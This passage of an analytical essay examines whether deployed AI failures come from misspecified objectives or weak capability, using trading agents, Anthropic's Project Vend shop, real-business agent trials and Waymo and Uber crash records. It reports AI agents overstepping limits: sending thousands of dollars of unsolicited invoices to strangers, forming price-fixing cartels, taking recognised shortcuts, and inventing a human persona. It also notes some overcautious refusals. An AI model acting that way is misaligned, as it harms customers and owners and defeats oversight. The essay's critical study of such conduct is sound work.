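Researchers have built tests on live prices so that models can't benefit from remembering past ones. *AI-Trader* (2025) follows six models in US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and makes each agent find its own information. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compares 21 models. *When Agents Trade* (2025) runs the same agent designs with different models, which helps separate the effect of the design from that of the model. However, tests with a few small accounts would be unlikely to reveal the collusion that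 Dou and colleagues found among simulated traders.

### What a few weeks of profit can hide

Live results are also very noisy. If a highly leveraged account with no trading advantage typically rises or falls by 5% a day, luck alone gives its 17-day return a standard deviation of about 21% (5% × √17). The best of six such independent accounts would gain about 26% on average, slightly more than Qwen3-Max did.

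Claude took a lead in the first contest and quickly lost it. On 19 October, with its account worth $10,259, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoins at $108,026 each, a position of about $67,000. The position closed automatically the next day when the price reached Claude's target of $111,000. Bitcoin had risen by less than 3%, but the trade made about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. Just before the sale, Claude's total return was 22.96%, higher than the return that eventually won the contest, but it finished down 30.81%.

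Longer winning streaks can also be misleading. Suppose a strategy has a 98% chance each week of gaining 1% and a 2% chance of losing 60%. It loses an average of 0.22% per week (0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60%), yet has a 94% chance of showing a profit after three weeks and an 89% chance after six. A model that picked this strategy to maximise expected profit would have made a mistake. But if the good weeks brought 2% instead, the strategy would gain an average of 0.76% per week, and an agent told only to maximise profit should use it. An owner who could not afford to lose 60% would have given the agent the wrong objective and would probably see only profits during the trial.

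Few short trials will include a market failure like those of 2010 and 2012. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a post on the blog magis, describes the results of language-model traders so far as indistinguishable from random.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

Agents make a wider range of mistakes running a shop than trading, because they have to deal with suppliers and customers. In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The instructions for the shop, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, take notes and talk to customers, while people restocked the shelves.

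Claudius lost money, mostly through decisions a profit-seeking shopkeeper would have avoided. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave away other items and told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also offered employees a 25% discount. When an employee pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

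For about a day, Claudius also behaved as if it were a person. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic does not fully understand why this happened.

The written instruction was not the main cause of this behaviour, since a system that pursued profit perfectly would not have behaved this way. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, because an assistant can usually do its job well by pleasing the person in the conversation, but a shopkeeper cannot. The instruction also left out many things the company cared about, but the agent did not pursue profit hard enough for most of those omissions to matter, which is the reverse of the usual worry about misspecification.

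### Better models and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the companies ran Claudius on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius a customer database, a better web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

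Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes. How much each change contributed is hard to measure because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the phase. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, so part of the improvement may have come from easier conditions.

The companies also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius, partly to stop Claudius from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Someone who counted only discounts would have seen a large improvement while the shop was giving up revenue in other ways. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which may explain why Cash shared many of Claudius's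 weaknesses.

Other mistakes involved the law. An employee asked Claudius to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee told the agents that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the deal. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Not knowing a law is a capability failure, but the instruction to make a profit gave the agents no particular reason to check whether their deals were legal.

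Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs other agents and hires people for the physical work. One of these agents, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of turning a profit. In the shop's first two weeks, Luna placed large unnecessary orders and made staff scheduling mistakes, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

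### Strangers who received invoices

Limits left out of the prompt mattered more in Bottleneck Labs' trial, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The company gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Over 72 hours, the agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers.

Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public software projects for problems. When email providers blocked its messages, it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe would email the recipients itself. It sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to people who had not ordered anything. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 collected email addresses from job seekers' public posts, advertised a CV service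 to them, and sent $81 in unsolicited invoices after reaching its email limit.

This is a much clearer case of misspecification. The invoices averaged $247, so if one recipient in a hundred had paid, each invoice would have earned an average of about $2.47 at almost no cost. The prompt gave the agent no reason to consider the recipients' annoyance or the risk that someone would pay by mistake. An agent that pursued the written objective perfectly might have found a better business, but it would also have sent the invoices if it expected them to be profitable. Nobody paid, so Qwen also failed at the written objective.

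The damage was small because recipients complained and the researchers responded by stopping both agents and voiding every invoice. A company that left hundreds of agents running and ignored complaints could have done far more harm with the same prompt.

Andon Labs set explicit limits in a more recent trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. As Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money:

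| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The three models were ranked by profit, so the one that sold nothing came first. An agent that spent nothing would have ranked above all three. New businesses usually spend money before they earn any, so profit over 77 hours is a poor measure of how well a model can run one.

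Agents have done better in simulated shops. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,514.70 at the end of a simulated year. That test gives the model an existing type of business and much more time, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the move to the real world alone.

### The $250,000 tip

An agent can also lose money for reasons other than faulty instructions. On 22 February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency named after the agent to a stranger on the social network X. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee had built the agent days earlier, funded it with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

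A stranger asked a language-model agent for 4 SOL, worth a little over $300, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. According to COIN360, blockchain records show that the agent sent 52.43 million LOBSTAR tokens in one transaction. The agent admitted the error on X and valued the tokens at $250,000. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values them at $441,000. The recipient got only about $40,000 for them, according to *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*. That article also mentions speculation that the transfer was a publicity stunt, so the motive is less certain than the payment.

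Several analysts blamed the transfer on a decimal error, because 4 SOL would have been worth about 52,439 tokens, roughly a thousandth of the number the agent sent. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) summarises a different explanation from the agent's creator, Nik Pash. According to Pash, a crash had wiped the agent's conversation record, so it failed to account for tokens it already held and misjudged its balance when it tried to make a small donation.

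Under either explanation, a system that knew its balance and sent the amount it intended would have given away about $300. The loss therefore came from a software defect or a capability failure, and a more exact objective would have done little to prevent it, since the written instruction already ruled out mistakes. Making small gifts to strangers may also have conflicted with what the owner wanted, but that conflict would explain only about a thousandth of the tokens sent.

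Brokers now offer trading agents to ordinary customers. Finder reviewed five platforms, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all of them leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood lets its support staff compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which could help distinguish a badly worded instruction from an agent's failure to follow a good one.

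### Whether capable models infer the limits

A strong objection to worrying about unstated limits is that language models can infer much of what people leave out. Their training data includes a vast amount of text about how shops, contracts and manners work, and developers train them to follow the intention behind a request. A capable model should therefore interpret "make a profit" as excluding fraud, just as a new employee would. If so, models could supply the outside norms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought an ordinary reward optimiser would lack, and owners could state objectives less exactly as models improved.

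Some of the evidence supports this. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, although selling to those customers might have been profitable. Cash dropped the onion contract once it learned of the law. OpenAI's GPT-6 models took almost no shortcuts in the results from Luo and colleagues and from Gray Swan. In Andon Labs' business trial, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service. Such caution can cost an owner money, so a model can also infer limits the owner did not intend.

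Capable models also crossed obvious limits in 2026. Qwen raised the objection to its invoices in its reasoning, then dismissed it, which suggests that it could identify the unstated limit but gave it too little weight. The agents in BaitBench also often took shortcuts that they had recognised or questioned. Dragan raised this worry about the house of cards, that a model may know what people want without acting on it. Distill Intelligence, a site that collects news about AI companies, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs of Andon Labs' simulated vending business.

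The exact wording of an instruction can make a large difference to what models do, which suggests that they don't reliably infer intentions. Nof1 found in 2025 that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt had large effects on trading. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, an explicit ban prevented far more shortcuts than a general warning, although they did not test GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

A better test would give the same model a business instruction with and without a list of the owner's limits, such as "make a profit" alone and then with the limits added. The difference in violations would measure how much the model fails to infer the limits when they are not listed. If the objection is right, this difference should shrink with each generation of models, both in simulation and with real customers. Bottleneck Labs used an open-ended prompt and Andon Labs used explicit rules, but their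 results cannot be compared this way because they tested different models with different budgets.

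## Recall filings and safety records of driverless taxis

Companies can keep a trading agent's failures private, but in the United States a manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and arrange a recall. For a driverless taxi fleet, a recall usually means a software update, because the company owns all the cars and can update them remotely.

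Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, has filed several of these reports. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counts the school-bus recall of December 2025 as the company's fourth in two years, and at least four more followed in 2026. The filings sometimes describe what the software prioritized, which outsiders rarely learn about a commercial system. But they are short, and Waymo, which wrote them, left the "Description of the cause" field blank in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction. The test of perfect perception and perfect pursuit therefore can't settle some cases.

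One example is an earlier recall over barriers. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, Waymo acknowledged 16 collisions with stationary objects between 2022 and the end of 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers and gives the cause as "NR". Hitting a thin chain is a capability failure if the car doesn't detect it, but the objective is at fault if the car detects the chain and its planner penalizes hitting it too little.

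### School buses and the rule against blocking traffic

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation.

Waymo's software already had features to keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August, the company released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and deployed it broadly in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The software then prioritized clearing the path over waiting, and the car passed the bus while its lights were flashing or its stop arm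 was out.

A hypothetical planner that subtracts 10 points for blocking a priority vehicle and 4 for passing a stopped school bus behaves the same way. If the predictor gives a 10% chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, waiting loses 1 point on average, so the car waits. If an update raises that estimate to 60%, waiting loses 6 points on average and the car passes the bus, even though the penalties haven't changed. If the penalty for passing the bus were more than 10 points, the car would wait whatever the predictor's estimate was.

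The most likely explanation for these failures is a misspecified objective that did no visible harm until worse predictions exposed it. They were capability failures in the narrow sense that a car that predicted perfectly would have known it was not in the way of a bus that was loading children and not trying to move. But the software's order of priorities also looks wrong. If a city bus really had been stuck behind the car, the same software could have driven past the children to let it through, even with perfect prediction. Waymo's repair also suggests that the priorities were wrong, because the new software no longer puts clearing the way above waiting for a school bus.

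This case complicates the frequency claim. The flaw appeared in service, and whatever tests Waymo ran on the August update evidently missed it. But the distribution shift came from inside the car. The buses and streets had not changed, but the planner started to receive different predictions about the same situations. A company can therefore trigger an old error in the objective by changing another part of the system.

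Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carried on. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The filing lists 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

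The school districts' records include more incidents than that. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

### Most of the incidents came after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, covering 2,895 of the cars. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the new software.

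The majority of incidents coming after the fix doesn't show that it failed completely, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty update had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while roughly nine months of school passed between the fix and the new inquiry. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by 72%. The real figures are unavailable because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

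The investigation also covered more than the behaviour Waymo had repaired. In its December 2025 request for information, NHTSA asked about any allegation that a car had passed a bus that was about to load, loading or finishing loading. Only some of these incidents would involve a car moving out of a priority vehicle's way. The later incidents may have had other causes, which the new inquiry is meant to identify.

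Waymo says its cars have received no citations for passing stopped school buses since March 2026. Bot Mutiny could not check the claim. If true, it is fairly strong evidence of improvement, because the 12 citations in the recall filing fell within 51 days, or about 1.6 a week, and at that rate 20 weeks of school would have produced about 33. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket. The Austin bus in an incident on 12 January 2026 had stop-arm cameras that photograph passing cars, and a district without such cameras would probably record far fewer violations.

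### A remote assistant's wrong answer

No change to the car's priorities would have removed the cause of the January incident. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. An empty Waymo was travelling towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up students in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it.

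The car then sent a prompt to a remote assistant, a person who can advise a driverless car from a distance. The prompt read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other passenger vehicles, including one that had been following the Waymo, also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

A car with perfect perception would not have needed to ask, so this was a capability failure, in which a person supplied the wrong information. The objective may have played a part as well, because designers have to decide how much evidence the car needs before it moves. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and assistants answer wrongly one time in a hundred. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

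(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

An 8% chance of driving past boarding children is too high when the taxi could wait a little longer instead. If a second assistant independently answered "No" too, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not include the software's confidence or the assistants' error rate.

### Slowing down for a flood

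On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit came to a flooded section too deep to cross. The car detected that it might not be able to cross the water, but it only slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes a defect that may cause a car on faster roads to slow for such water without stopping.

Of all the recalls, this one looks most like pure misspecification, because the sensors detected the hazard and the car responded wrongly. However, Waymo uses the word "potentially" to describe what the car detected, so the software may have been unsure how deep the water was. The filing does not establish whether the software would have stopped the car if it had known the water was too deep.

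Even so, the objective determines what a car does when it is unsure. Stopping in a fast lane is also risky because another driver may hit the car from behind, so the designers have to weigh one danger against the other. If they score driving into deep water as 50 times worse than stopping, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds 2%. If they score it as only twice as bad, the car should keep going until the chance reaches 50%. A penalty that works on most wet roads could easily be too low for a flood.

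Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This reduced the danger without correcting the car's response to water. In a May 2026 letter, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development.

### Cones on the freeway

By November 2026, Waymo was running driverless cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

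The first six events took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo says the cars did not recognise signs announcing closed ramps and drove past them into construction zones. Failing to recognise a sign is a capability failure, but the closures had been planned, so better information about roadworks could also have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes of this sort.

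On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, this happened because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Suppose a truck is drifting towards a Waymo and the lane beyond the cones looks empty. If the car recognises the construction zone but swerves into it because it gives too little weight to the people working there, its objective is misspecified. If it mistakes the coned-off lane for an ordinary one, its objective may be adequate and its perception poor.

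Elliot Slade, a passenger, told The Washington Times (2026) that his Waymo "started freaking out" as it approached a point where several lanes merged. His account suggests that the car had trouble with the scene, although he could not see what the software detected.

Waymo's remedy addressed both explanations. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company began installing it on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

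Twelve of these 13 events happened on two dates, which supports the concern that shared software makes failures coincide. When several cars enter the same closure, workers may have little time to clear the lane between one car and the next.

### The June fix did not hold

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones on Highway 101 near Burlingame, in the Bay Area, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

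The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo tried to overtake California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The officers were running what Californians call a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it and clear a stretch of road ahead.

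California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 11 November. The order covered Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department as finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" in the cars' repeated entries into construction zones. The DMV noted that the Burlingame incident happened despite the earlier restrictions and repairs. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

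Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no final remedy, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which is again consistent with both a capability failure and a misspecified objective.

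The two sets of events are similar in size, with 13 entries in Waymo's filings for the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 for the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The comparison is rough because the fleet had grown, the second recall also covers a newer generation of the software, and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. If the cars passed many more closures in the autumn, the June fix may have prevented a good share of the errors, though clearly not enough of them.

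### Instructions from police officers

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, over intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. In the collision that led to the recall, a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

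The car needed a rule for how long an instruction lasts. Better cameras might not have helped, because the truck would still have blocked their view. When an officer tells a human driver to stop, the driver will normally stay stopped even if a truck passes between them, because the instruction stands until the officer changes it. If Waymo's software had such a rule but lost track of the officer, this was a capability failure. If it was written to obey the traffic light again whenever it detected no officer, the objective was wrong, and a car pursuing it perfectly would have made the same mistake.

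During the traffic break, a planner with no category for such an event might have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle and tried to pass it, even if the software detected the car perfectly. Driving on the shoulder would still be odd, and suggests that the software either misread the shoulder as a lane or put too little weight on staying off it.

Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but slowed down on first meeting one because a police officer swerving with lights on clearly doesn't want to be overtaken. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made the same point about contracts, where custom fills in the unwritten terms. A driverless car can follow a custom only if its designers specified it or the car learned it in training.

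### Fewer injuries than human drivers

The recalled fleet nevertheless has a very good crash record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its cars had "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

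A comparison like this divides the fleet's injury crashes per mile by the rate for human drivers, so a reduction of 82% means a ratio of 0.18. For example, if comparable human drivers had two injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 540 over 270 million miles, and Waymo would have had about 97. Chance alone could plausibly move a count of that size by about 20% in either direction, which would put the reduction between 78% and 86%.

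The choice of which human drivers to compare with the taxis affects the result more than chance does. City streets have more junctions and pedestrians than rural highways, so comparing city taxis with all American driving would make the taxis look less safe than they are. Comparing their freeway miles with human driving in city centres would make them look safer than they are. Unreported minor crashes also make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo has an interest in the result, but even if its estimate of the human injury rate were twice the true rate, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. The estimate would have to be more than five times the true rate to eliminate the advantage, which seems unlikely.

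Waymo's record over 270 million miles is good evidence against the idea that misspecified objectives in deployed systems usually lead to serious harm. Its software probably had several flawed priorities over that distance, yet the cars injured far fewer people than human drivers would have. The record is less conclusive about deaths, since Kalra and Paddock's calculation required about 275 million miles without a death.

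The crash record is much less informative about the particular errors in the recalls. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone slightly improves the statistics, because it adds mileage without adding a crash. The rate of injury crashes per mile is itself a proxy for safe driving, and it leaves out near misses and the fright of a child who has to jump back. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 freeway events of the autumn, but that result is compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per event. Even that upper bound is too low, because three of the events happened together.

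A comparison with human drivers also cannot show whether a fleet makes these errors more often on public roads than in trials. The fleet could be five times safer than human drivers and still make far more of these errors on public roads than it did in trials.

In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Until the agencies report their findings, there is no good basis for saying whether the software contributed or what kind of failure it was.

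### Whether deployment corrects the objective

Hogan is optimistic about the recalls. Nobody can list every strange situation in advance, Hogan argues, so engineers will have to solve each one as the cars encounter it, much as human drivers learn, until the cars behave well "recall by recall". A Waymo spokesperson, quoted by Wilkins, likewise called the November recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology as the company moves into more complex driving. On this view, designers discover what their objective omitted by deploying the cars, and the recalls are a sign that this process works.

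The dates in the filings provide a partial test:

| Problem | First event in the filing | Change in place across the fleet | Days | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 | More violations, though Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (restrictions only) | 0 | Final remedy still under development in May |
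| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 | 11 more entries into closed lanes in October and November |

Waymo changed thousands of cars within weeks of the first known error, and that speed supports the optimistic view. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in January belonged to other people, whose driving a software update can't improve. The freeway restrictions in May also kept Waymo's cars from repeating the error throughout the 79 days.

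Keeping cars away from floods and freeways works immediately, because they no longer encounter the situations they might mishandle. Changing how the software responds is harder, since the new response has to work at closures the engineers have not yet seen. A repair that worked on every recorded example can fail when cones are arranged in a new way. Luo and colleagues saw a similar problem with benchmarks, where agents found another route to the hidden material after the first patch.

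Updates can also introduce errors. The school-bus violations began with a change to the prediction software that Waymo presumably intended as an improvement. A fleet whose software changes every few weeks gets regular fixes, but each release can also expose a priority that had never before affected the cars' behavior.

Slow feedback only partly explains the freeway errors. Eight cars had entered closed lanes by 6 November, and Waymo knew enough to release an update that day, but it kept the service running until after the DMV intervened. In May it had restricted freeway driving one day after the Bay Area events. A company that learns of an error may therefore not correct it promptly, particularly when stopping the service costs money and nobody has been hurt.

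The evidence so far supports a modest version of Hogan's view. Deployment exposed errors that testing had missed, and Waymo could narrow the operating scope of its whole fleet in a day. Waymo has not yet shown that it can correct the cars' behaviour around closed lanes, and this will matter more as its fleet grows. Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans to increase its fleet to 20,000 cars. If each car entered closed lanes as often as in October and early November, a fleet of that size would do so about 49 times in 40 days.

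## Official investigations of two car crashes and two market failures

Investigators of a fatal crash or a market collapse can often learn far more about the cause than Waymo's recall filings contain, because they can get the system's logs, its design rules and interviews with the people who ran it. The reports on four older cases give enough detail to apply the test of perfect perception and perfect pursuit with some confidence. Two cases involve self-driving cars, and two involve ordinary trading programs, which did not learn and only followed rules their programmers had written.

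### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted the movements of nearby objects. The software classified each object as, for example, a vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and combined the object's past positions with a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software assumed they would stay where they were. Pedestrians had no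 explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software might still predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Her class then changed repeatedly, but it was never "pedestrian":

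| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
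| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A few of her past positions would have shown that she was moving across the road, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. Even when it kept one classification long enough to use her positions, it predicted that she would follow the lane as a car or bicycle would.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if the maximum braking it allowed could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the car sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

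The delay probably mattered less than the errors before it. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres, so full braking might just have saved her. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so braking immediately within that limit would only have lowered the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away and could have stopped by braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, well below the software's limit of 7.

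By the test of perfect perception, this was mainly a capability failure, because a car that knew where the woman was going would have braked in time under Uber's rules. The software assigned no goal to people away from crosswalks, and the NTSB blames the wrong predictions partly on a design that made no allowance for jaywalking. This omission was in the software's model of how people move rather than in how it weighed outcomes, although it resembles a flaw in the objective. ISO would call it an insufficiency of specification, a category that is evidently wider than goal misspecification.

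The rule for unavoidable collisions does fail the test. Suppose a person steps out from behind a van, 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph. The car can't stop in time, but braking at 7 metres per second squared would cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. Under Uber's rule, even a car with perfect perception would slow only gradually and hit the person at a much higher speed, because the rule assigned no value to making a crash less severe. Uber relied on the operator to brake in such cases.

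The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Uber had video of its operators but rarely checked it, so it was unlikely to discover that its main safeguard was unreliable. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one.

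Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but the results suggest that a fairly simple backup could have prevented the death.

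Jaywalking is not unusual, and the city had put up signs forbidding it at that spot, beside a brick pattern on the median that looked like a footpath. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if they had made no similar error on any of those trips, the rule of three would have put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about one in 17,000 trips. Uber could have learned little about the risk to pedestrians from its records of earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. The records listed 37 across all its test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

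The crash is also hard to classify as either testing or deployment, because it happened during a supervised trial on a public road. An error can do as much harm in a trial as in service if the supervisor isn't watching. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and allowed it to brake hard to make a crash less severe. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

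### A pedestrian under a Cruise taxi

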